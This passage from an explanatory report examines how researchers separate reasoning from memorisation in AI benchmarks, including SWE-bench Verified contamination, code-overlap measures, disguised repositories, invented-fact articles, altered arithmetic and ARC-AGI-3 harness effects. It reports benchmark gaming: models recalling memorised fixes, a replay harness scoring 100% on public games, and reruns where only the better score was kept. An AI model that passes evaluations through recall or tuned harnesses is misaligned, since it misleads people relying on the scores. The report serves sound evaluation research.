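The method records the model's internal activity on versions of a problem that the model answers correctly. It measures how far the activity on each new version is from this typical pattern, and a large distance usually goes with a wrong answer. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 versions with the largest distances, and repeats this 15 times.

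On GSM-Symbolic's templates, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 9.0% from the original problems to the versions found by the search, compared with 2.2% for the same number of random versions. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell by 17.6% on the versions found by the search and 9.7% on the random ones. Llama-3.1-70B fell by only 2.3% on the versions found by the search.

A small average gap can hide versions that a model reliably gets wrong, which matters to anyone who needs every answer to be right. Finding such versions is not evidence of memorisation, because a search for failures will find some in any imperfect solver. Versions with the same logic can also differ in difficulty. For example, 787 × 868 is harder than 7 × 8, though both are a single multiplication. Mondorf and colleagues found that versions of medium difficulty mostly led to small arithmetic errors.

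A useful follow-up would be to identify what the hard versions share, such as numbers with many digits, and draw fresh versions with that feature. If the model also fails those, the search has found a real weakness rather than a set of unlucky draws.

### Where the strongest models stand

The gap on school arithmetic had almost disappeared for the best models by 2024, and closer checking has not supported the large drop reported when irrelevant sentences are added. Results on harder problems are mixed. Hao and colleagues cite a 2026 test that made 13 kinds of textual change to problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and found leading models largely resilient.

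Their own follow-up tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong open model from 2026, on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. Random names lowered its score by 11.8 points and new settings lowered it by 23.7 points. The second figure comes from the 76 problems for which both versions had a valid answer. The model solved 24 of them only in the original form and six only in the new form. If the change made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 trials. The follow-up did not control for difficulty, so this gap has the same ambiguity as the others.

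None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the claim that language models cannot reason rests on results from models that are now well behind the best. The claim also does not fit the gold-medal scores that AI systems achieved in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Only one small test involved an agent, Intel's DeepMath, which can run Python code. It solved 11 of 40 original Putnam problems and eight of the versions with new settings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

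### What a gap, or no gap, can show

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the original problems, and could have solved a share s of those anyway. If the new versions are equally hard, the gap is

m(1 − s).

If a model has memorised m = 30% of the answers and can solve s = 40% of the problems without them, the gap is 18 points. With s = 95%, the gap is 1.5 points, which a benchmark of 100 problems could not detect. A strong model can therefore have memorised 30% of a benchmark and show almost no gap, because it could have solved most of those problems anyway. The gap measures how much memorisation raised the score, but not how much the model has memorised. Someone relying on the score usually wants to know the first.

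A gap of zero suggests that memorisation did not inflate a model's score, but it does not prove that the training data were free of the original problems. The measured gap also has a margin of error. GPT-4o's gap of 0.1 points on GSM-Symbolic has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so memorisation could have added up to about 4 points to its original score. A model trained on the same templates may also show no gap yet still fail on a new kind of problem.

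A gap well above its margin of error shows that some aspect of the change affects performance, but not which one. A model trained before the original problems were published cannot have memorised them, so its gap can serve as a baseline for difficulty, much as a fixed solver's can for numerical problems. If a newer model has a clearly larger gap, memorisation is a reasonable explanation for the difference, provided that the same things are difficult for both models.

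## Disguising familiar software projects and familiar facts

A bug in a real software project usually has no numbers to vary, so the designer can instead change how the project looks, for example by renaming its files and functions, while keeping the bug and the tests that check its fix. This meaning-preserving change should have little effect on an agent that works out where the bug is, and more on one that has seen the project and the fix before.

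### Signs of recall in SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is an old bug whose fix is already public. The agent sees the bug report and the old code, and succeeds if its repair passes the hidden tests that came with the developers' fix.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and recall of memorised answers as the reasons. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests require a detail that the task's issue report never mentions, such as a function with a particular name.

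Faults like these make recall more valuable, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the missing detail. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for about 6 points of its score.

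OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix with its line numbers from little more than the task's identifier. These examples show that all three models had already seen some of the tasks, but not what proportion of them.

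In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without the code, and had experts judge whether its replies contained details it had not been told. The experts found such details for every model tested, on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes replies that only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with Django could sometimes guess. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled the fix itself or details of the tests, which is much harder to explain as guesswork.

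OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning revealed fewer and weaker cases of recall there. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Anthropic kept reporting these benchmarks but screened the problems for signs of memorisation. In a footnote to its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, it said that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when the flagged problems were excluded. A blog post, *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, objects that the headline score of 64.3% still included those problems, and that Anthropic did not identify them or give the score without them.

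Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the screening in more detail. A Claude model compares each repair with the original fix and estimates the probability of memorisation. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the card, the Claude model looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic removes a problem for all models if the screen flags it for any one of them. At the reference threshold, the screening removed 8% to 15% of the problems and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

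This is good evidence about the lead but weaker evidence about the scores. A model may remember which file contained the bug and then write its own repair, and comparing the two repairs would not reveal that.

### Measuring copied code

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, looked for copying on a larger scale. In their benchmark, from Meta, an agent gets an empty folder and a specification and must write a complete program. Each of the 186 tasks comes from a public project whose code may be in the training data. The agent has no internet access, so long stretches of the original code in its program probably come from memory.

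To measure the overlap, they split both programs into tokens, which here are the words and symbols of the programming language, and take every run of 12 consecutive tokens. If G is the collection of runs in the agent's code and R is the collection in the original, then

overlap = |G ∩ R| / |G|.

For example, a 1,000-token program contains 989 such runs. If the agent copied one block of 500 tokens and wrote the rest itself, 489 of the runs would match, an overlap of 49%.

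| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6, never exceeded 34% overlap. Programs written independently to the same specification therefore seem to share at most about a third of their runs, and a 90% overlap is very hard to explain without memorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol's result also shows that a model can do well on this benchmark without copying.

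Copying raised the scores surprisingly little. Opus 5's solve rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on tasks with over 50% overlap than on the others, Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher, and Fable 5's was 0.6 points lower. Even if copying caused Opus 5's entire difference, it affected only 25 of 186 tasks, so it would have added about 1.3 points to the total. That difference is no larger than its standard error of about 10 points. One reason for the small effect may be that overlap is measured as a share of the agent's own code, so an agent that copies one file perfectly but leaves out the rest of the program has 100% overlap and still fails.

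The measure also misses disguised copying. An agent that reproduces the original logic but changes at least one token in every run of 12 has an overlap of zero, because one changed token breaks every run that contains it.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) compared successful solutions with the reference solutions on two other kinds of task and found no clear evidence of leaked solutions. They measured overlap as the number of added lines found in both solutions divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.08 to 0.11 when agents wrote new tests for existing code. When agents reorganised code without changing its behaviour, the average was 0.35 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

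"Little overlap" is a fair description of the first result but not of the second. If two solutions add 100 lines each and have 67 in common, together they contain 133 different lines, and the measure is 67/133, or 0.50. Opus 4.6's average of 0.51 therefore means that its solutions shared about two-thirds of their added lines with the reference. This may not be a sign of copying, because reorganising code largely means moving existing lines, and two programmers who move the same function will add the same lines. But the average would also fit a mixture of copied and original solutions. Raghavendra and colleagues accept that their comparison cannot rule out contamination.

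### A disguise for a whole project

Chen and colleagues disguise the project before the agent sees it. Their tool, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change, and a seed determines the details:

- **The bug report.** A language model rewords the report, a second model checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
- **Names.** The tool gives new names to the project's files, modules, functions and variables, but not to Python's own commands or outside libraries. It replaces each word consistently. If "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in every other name too.
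- **Order.** The tool shuffles the functions and classes within a file, except where one has to come before another for the code to load.
- **Code.** An agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves in the same way, bug included.

The agent sees new names, but the real project keeps its original ones. A translator converts between the two. When the agent asks to open a renamed file, the translator opens the original and shows its contents with the new names.

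The other two changes to the code alter the files themselves, so they could accidentally fix the bug or introduce a new one. Chen and colleagues therefore run the project's tests on every altered version and keep it only if all the tests that passed before still pass and those that failed because of the bug still fail. People also compared 100 random tasks for each kind of change with the originals.

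Reordering and rewriting apply only to the files that the original fix changed, because processing whole projects would be too expensive. This could make the disguised problems slightly too easy, since rewritten code that looks out of place might draw attention to the bug.

The agents all used the same simple harness, and each disguised score is an average over three seeds.

| Model | Original | New report | New names | New order | New code | All four |
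|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | | | | | 42.3% |

Renaming alone accounts for DeepSeek's entire loss and more than half of each GPT model's loss. Rewording the bug report had almost no effect, so these models do not seem to depend on recognising its exact text. Gemini's 14.4-point loss is the largest, but Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its result is not comparable with the others.

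The agents also took more actions per task. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 11 to 20. More than 80% of the additional actions involved finding and reading code, or running small experiments on it, rather than editing and testing.

In one Django task, for example, the bug report concerns an automatically generated method whose name follows the pattern `get_FOO_display`. In the original project, the agent searched for that pattern in the folder where Django defines its data models and found the faulty code almost at once. In the disguised project, it had to list the files, search widely and build a small example to confirm what the code did. It submitted the same repair, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

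### The same disguise on newer tasks

The disguise may also have caused these losses by making the projects harder to work on. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the full disguise to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent bug reports. All 110 tasks were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could not have memorised their fixes.

| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks |
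|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, original | 46.8% | 17.27% |
| Pass rate, disguised | 35.6% | 17.27% |
| Actions per task, original | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| Actions per task, disguised | 19.8 | 17.1 |

Comparing the two losses is a stronger design than measuring either alone. On the old tasks, the disguise removes whatever help the model got from familiarity, and may also make the work harder. On the new tasks, it can only make the work harder. If the added difficulty is the same in both sets,

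loss from familiarity = loss on old tasks − loss on new tasks = 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise mainly removes familiar cues and does not make the tasks harder to solve. The loss on old tasks alone would combine the effects of lost cues and added difficulty, and a zero loss on new tasks alone would not show whether the model had memorised anything.

The pass rates do not support such a firm conclusion, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). If the disguise had lowered the pass rate by 11.2 points here too, the model would have lost 12 of those 19, and the control clearly rules that out. But added difficulty may instead reduce a model's successes by a fixed proportion. On SWE-bench Verified the model lost 24% of its successes, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks, a drop too small for the control to clearly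 rule out.

A loss of that size could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that between any two runs, five tasks change from pass to fail by chance and five change from fail to pass. A disguise that actually caused four or five more failures would still appear to cause no loss, or even a gain, about one time in seven. To detect such a loss four times out of five, the control would need roughly 600 tasks.

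The number of actions is better evidence, because every task contributes to it, including those the agent fails. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 76% on the old tasks and by 8% on the new ones. Without the disguise, the model took fewer actions on the old tasks than on the new ones, as it would if it was already familiar with those projects. The disguise brought the two averages much closer together.

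However, a model may know a project well without having memorised the answer to a task. SWE-bench Verified draws on some of the most popular Python projects, and models' training data includes a great deal about them besides the benchmark's bug fixes. Chen and colleagues report that the added effort was greater in well-known, long-established projects. The newer tasks may therefore differ from the old ones in the project's fame as well as in date. Testing the agent on recent Django bugs would help separate knowledge of the project from memorised fixes. If the disguise hurt the agent just as much on those bugs, its advantage would come from knowing Django, which is useful for real repairs.

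The researchers could also use the labels from their recall test to compare tasks within the same project. If the disguise lowers a model's performance more on tasks whose fix it recalled than on the others, memory of particular fixes is the more likely cause.

### Names help any programmer

Renaming can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Programmers choose names to explain what code does. `QuerySet` suggests a set of results from a database query, whereas its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting software. Some replacements in the Django example are good synonyms, such as `render_%s_label` for `get_%s_display`, but others lose information, such as `anchor.py` for `base.py`. A programmer who had never seen Django would probably work more slowly with the new names than with the originals.

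Results from questions about code also suggest that names carry a lot of information. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) removed all comments and documentation from ten of the projects used in SWE-bench but kept the names. On questions that the code itself can answer, scores changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked the same questions without access to the project, which measures what a model already knows. Access to the code raised the score by 0.23 on average, although part of that gain came from being able to cite specific files and functions.

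The control on newer tasks partly answers the objection that agents do worse because the new names are less clear, since those projects lost their meaningful names too. But the control covered only one model and could have missed a moderate drop in performance. A more direct test would have programmers unfamiliar with the project rate the clarity of the original and replacement names, and would use only replacements rated as clear as the originals. If agents still did worse, unclear names would no longer be a good explanation.

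### Invented facts in place of real ones

Questions about documents can be disguised in a similar way. A model that reads an article about the Apollo programme and answers correctly may have used the article or already known the answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers with invented ones. Unlike a renamed function, an invented date often changes the correct answer, but the steps for finding that answer stay the same.

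The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions for each. They then generated ten invented versions of every article, following rules that keep the text coherent. For example, if the original reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers of injured and dead must also add up to the invented total. Events stay in the same order, and lifespans stay realistic. The researchers also searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented names did not already exist.

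A language model drafted the templates and questions, but people had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. The annotation took about 200 hours, or two hours per article.

All nine models did worse on the invented articles, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which looks small but means that its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. The losses depended heavily on the kind of question:

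| Change in score, in points | Reasoning, new answer | Looking up a fact, new answer | Reasoning, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | −7.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −9.3 | −3.2 |

The questions in the last column serve as a control because they use the same invented articles, but their answers do not depend on the replaced details. The models' scores changed little on these questions, and the change was statistically significant for only three of the nine models, so unfamiliar names do not seem to make an article much harder to follow. Scores fell mainly on questions where the real answer no longer applied.

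GPT-OSS-120B lost as much on questions that involve looking up a stated fact (the middle column) as on the reasoning questions. Looking up a fact requires almost no reasoning, so it is harder to call this a weakness in reasoning.

Tighidet and colleagues then checked whether the models had answered from memory. Among the wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented articles, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the real-world fact. They conclude that models do not usually recite a stored answer instead of reasoning.

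This check can detect only one kind of recall. An article about an invented space programme contains nothing to prompt the model to recall Apollo's dates. The model could still have used those dates to answer, or to check its answer, when given the real article. Keeping the name "Apollo" and changing only the dates and numbers would be a better test, because a model that relied on memory would then give the real date. The researchers have released such a version of the articles.

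Their results for partly altered articles suggest that such conflicts matter. Accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A mixture of real and invented details seems harder for a model than an entirely invented article.

### Altered rules of arithmetic

Designers can also change a familiar rule. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes short calculations from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and alters the arithmetic in nine ways. In one version the plus sign means multiplication, so 123 + 10 is 1,230. In others, the solver must add a constant to every result or reverse the digits of every number. The researchers generated five sets of 405 questions, each from a different seed.

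They either state the rule or leave the model to infer it from up to 512 worked examples. With neither, models scored about 20%, because some answers stay the same, such as 2 + 2, which is 4 whether the sign means addition or multiplication. Without those questions, no model scored above 0.4%.

GPT-5 scored 83.7% when told the rule and 87.7% when given 512 examples instead. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, scored 81.7% with the rule and 51.3% with the examples. Testing both ways helps to show whether a model has trouble finding the rule or applying it. When reversing digits, Qwen2.5-72B was right 85.3% of the time with the rule and 24.9% without it, so its main problem was finding the rule. When writing results in another number base, it was right only 43.6% of the time even with the rule, so it also had trouble applying it.

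Scores with very few examples need careful interpretation, because several rules may fit the same examples. When O'Brien and colleagues also accepted answers that followed another rule consistent with every example, GPT-5's score after a single example rose by as much as 59 points. With 16 or more examples, this made almost no difference.

Many of the models' wrong answers were correct in ordinary arithmetic, which suggests that prior knowledge was interfering. To test this, the researchers replaced the operators with letters with no mathematical meaning, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. The model still had to work out what each symbol meant from examples, but it no longer had to ignore a familiar meaning.

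| Correct answers | Swapped operators, 8 examples | Letters, 8 examples | Swapped operators, 512 examples | Letters, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 57.8% | 19.5% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.3% | 87.1% | 52.5% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.8% | 96.4% | 44.5% | 99.6% |

The largest model could infer the meaning of an unfamiliar symbol almost perfectly, but it failed more than half the time when the symbol already meant something else. A model that had learned a general method for addition could still apply it whenever it saw a plus sign, so the low score on swapped operators does not show that the model memorised sums instead of learning to add. Letters are the fairer test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because swapped operators also test whether it can set aside an old one.

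## Secret and deliberately unfamiliar environments: the case of ARC-AGI-3

Giving a task new values, names or settings doesn't change what kind of task it is. A bug in a disguised copy of Django is still a bug in a Python project, and a model trained on thousands of bug reports has learned roughly how to approach one. To test how an agent handles unfamiliar kinds of task, a designer has to invent new ones and keep them secret so that no agent can be trained on them.

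The best-known attempt to tell reasoning from memorised answers is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. The first two versions relied mainly on keeping test tasks secret. The third, ARC-AGI-3, also makes its secret tasks different in kind from its public ones.

### Secret puzzles that resemble public ones

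Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, different for every task, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder rules and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, so a model cannot pass by reproducing published answers.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that hiding the tasks is no longer enough. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a developer can overfit to them without seeing any. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a process in which a model repeatedly invents tasks in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, most hidden ones will closely resemble a task in the training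 data. A public template generator has the same weakness, although in the ARC case the developer builds the generator.

Evidence that models have seen ARC data in training comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as arrays of whole numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, which match ARC's colours for those numbers. A model that had not seen ARC data in training would have had little reason to treat the numbers as colours.

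This is good evidence that Gemini 3 knew the format. It is much weaker evidence that practice raised its score, because any model trained on the public web could have picked up the colour code from discussions of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues believe the familiarity helps, but they say they cannot measure how much or tell whether developers intended it.

A designer could measure part of the effect by reassigning the numbers at random in each task, which would leave most of the rules intact. If scores fell, the model was relying on the usual assignment. The test would not measure any benefit from having practised similar rules, which is probably the larger part of the effect.

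### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small turn-based games. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. It can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. It has to find out by playing, and then finish a series of levels that add new complications.

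The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers. Players need only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. An in-house studio makes each game by hand and tries to avoid resemblances to existing video games and to its own earlier work. To test whether two games are too alike, the studio can write one program that solves both. If that program is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably share too much, which would make the newer one in effect a new instance of an old template.

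Other checks resemble those for degenerate instances. Random play for up to a million steps must not beat any level after the first, and the studio generally allows a random player at most one success in 10,000 attempts. The first level of each game is exempt because it serves as a wordless tutorial. In the game ls20, random play beats that level once in 355 attempts. Ten members of the public also try each game, and the studio keeps the game only if at least two of them complete every level.

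| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their makers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | Ranking entries in the Foundation's competition, which run offline |

The semi-private games could leak, because the Foundation has to send them to the companies it tests. It requires those companies to agree not to keep the data.

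According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both private sets are harder than the public one and deliberately out of distribution, with little overlap in how the games work. On the ladder of splits described earlier, they come close to unseen domains, although every game uses the same grid and controls.

### What the score measures

An agent can eventually stumble through many games by trying everything, so ARC-AGI-3 rewards finishing in few actions. If people typically need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, its score for that level is

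(h / a)².

Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower an agent's score. An unfinished level scores zero, and the credit for using fewer actions than people is capped. The Foundation usually stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as people need.

| Agent's actions compared with people's | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
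| Twice as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |

Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth and the last a third. An agent that completed the first three levels of every such game, but took twice as many actions as people, would score 10%. An agent can therefore score low on ARC-AGI-3 even after completing 60% of the levels.

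The squaring also widens the gap between an agent's scores on two sets of games. Suppose an agent finishes every level of both sets, but takes 1.5 times as many actions as people on the public games and 2.5 times as many on the private games, whose rules are harder to discover. It scores 44% on the public games and 16% on the private ones, although it has memorised nothing. Comparing the agent with people removes some of this effect, since a level that slows everyone down also raises h, but it doesn't correct for difficulty that slows the agent more than it slows people.

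The Foundation has also contradicted itself about how hard the public games are. Its paper calls them "materially easier" than the private ones. ARC Prize's later *Official Testing Policy* states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, and that a system should be expected to score higher on the semi-private games.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The whole gap could be due to difficulty if the semi-private games are harder, but if they are easier, it suggests familiarity with the public games. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and chance could also contribute, because the Foundation tests each configuration only once.

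### Harnesses that people build for the games

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In the first, an agent has knowledge of particular public games. As an extreme example, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human play, much like the click-replaying scripts described earlier. In the second, an agent has knowledge of this type of game in general, either from training on similar games or from strategies that a person wrote into the harness. Testing on secret games exposes the first kind but not necessarily the second.

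To test how well hand-built strategies transfer to other games, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. The benefit varied widely by game. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

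The Foundation concludes that the model can read the grid and operate the controls, since it played TR87 almost perfectly once it had the right strategy. The 97.1% score supports this well. The Foundation also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to new ones. The example supports this less well, because TR87 is not among the three games that the paper names as targets. The harness seems to have worked on one new game and failed on another, and two games are too few to show which outcome is more common.

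The Foundation decided to keep custom harnesses off its official leaderboard and give every model the same short prompt and no extra tools, like a person arriving at the testing centre without having heard of the games. It argues that a clever harness adds its builder's intelligence to the score, while the benchmark is supposed to measure how a general system handles something it was not prepared for. Self-reported results with any harness can go on a separate community leaderboard.

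This was stricter than the Foundation's earlier practice. In late 2025 it had verified an outside harness for ARC-AGI-2 that raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. It listed such results in a separate category.

### A low score that memory settings tripled

All the official scores in the first months were very low. On the semi-private games, Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok 4.20 (0.10%). Neither of the next two models beat Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

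Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%, but with a different prompt. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation had reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. The Foundation did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so some of the improvement may come from the new wording.

GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% in July. The low score puzzled its developers, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to the official harness.

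Sol writes private reasoning before each move, but the official harness discarded it after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33, and an agent that took as many would have lost the start of that level from its record before finishing it.

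OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

A harness made for the benchmark went much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol has therefore had at least four different scores:

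| Games | Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| Public | Official | 13.3% |
| Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Public | Schema | 95.4% |

Only the two middle rows isolate the effect of memory. The last figure is the least informative about new games, because Schema's makers could study the public games. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, they also reran that game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

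The middle rows show that Sol nearly tripled its public score, without any new knowledge of the games, once it could remember what it had already worked out. Its official score of 7.8% on unfamiliar games therefore doesn't mean that it could not reason about anything outside its training. Much of what looked like a failure to reason was lost memory. OpenAI reports this comparison only for Sol, so it is unknown whether the even lower scores of earlier models had the same cause.

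### Two fair questions about harnesses

OpenAI argues that a useful evaluation should run models the way customers do. Its models are trained to keep their earlier reasoning and do so in ChatGPT and Codex, so an evaluation that discards this reasoning tests them in a setup that customers don't use. OpenAI turned on the two settings after studying Sol's attempts at ARC-AGI-3, which is a mild form of tuning to a benchmark, but both settings already existed and neither contains anything about games.

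Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3.

That is a sensible limit, but it makes scores harder to interpret than when every model used the same minimal harness, because a difference between two models may now come from the memory systems their companies supply. The Decoder's headline also compares scores from different sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games, while Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2% is from the leaderboard that uses the semi-private ones.

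The Foundation now reports results separately for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations, so its results show how well the model plays with the memory it was trained to use.

### GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games

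In September 2026 the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, both on the semi-private games. These come from different reasoning settings, which control how long the model thinks, so the full results are a better guide:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
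|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, probably because the model no longer had to rediscover the game at each move. Runs with the adapter also cost less, at $17,000 to $19,000 each compared with $26,000 to $48,000 for the Standard harness, because Astra finished in fewer actions.

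Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In Astra's replays, the Foundation saw it reduce each game to a compact set of logical rules and invent a shorthand for tracking the position.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Foundation was more cautious. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Foundation was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling the model AGI was lacking.

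Astra could have seen the games before, since companies' servers had been receiving the semi-private set since March and it might have leaked despite the agreements. The best argument against this is the difference between the results with the two harnesses. A model that had memorised winning moves would have little need to remember its own reasoning, so it should have done well with either harness. Astra scored only 38.6% with the Standard harness and the medium setting. It may still have recognised some rules or patterns, but it clearly had to work out much of each game as it played.

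### The results of December 2026

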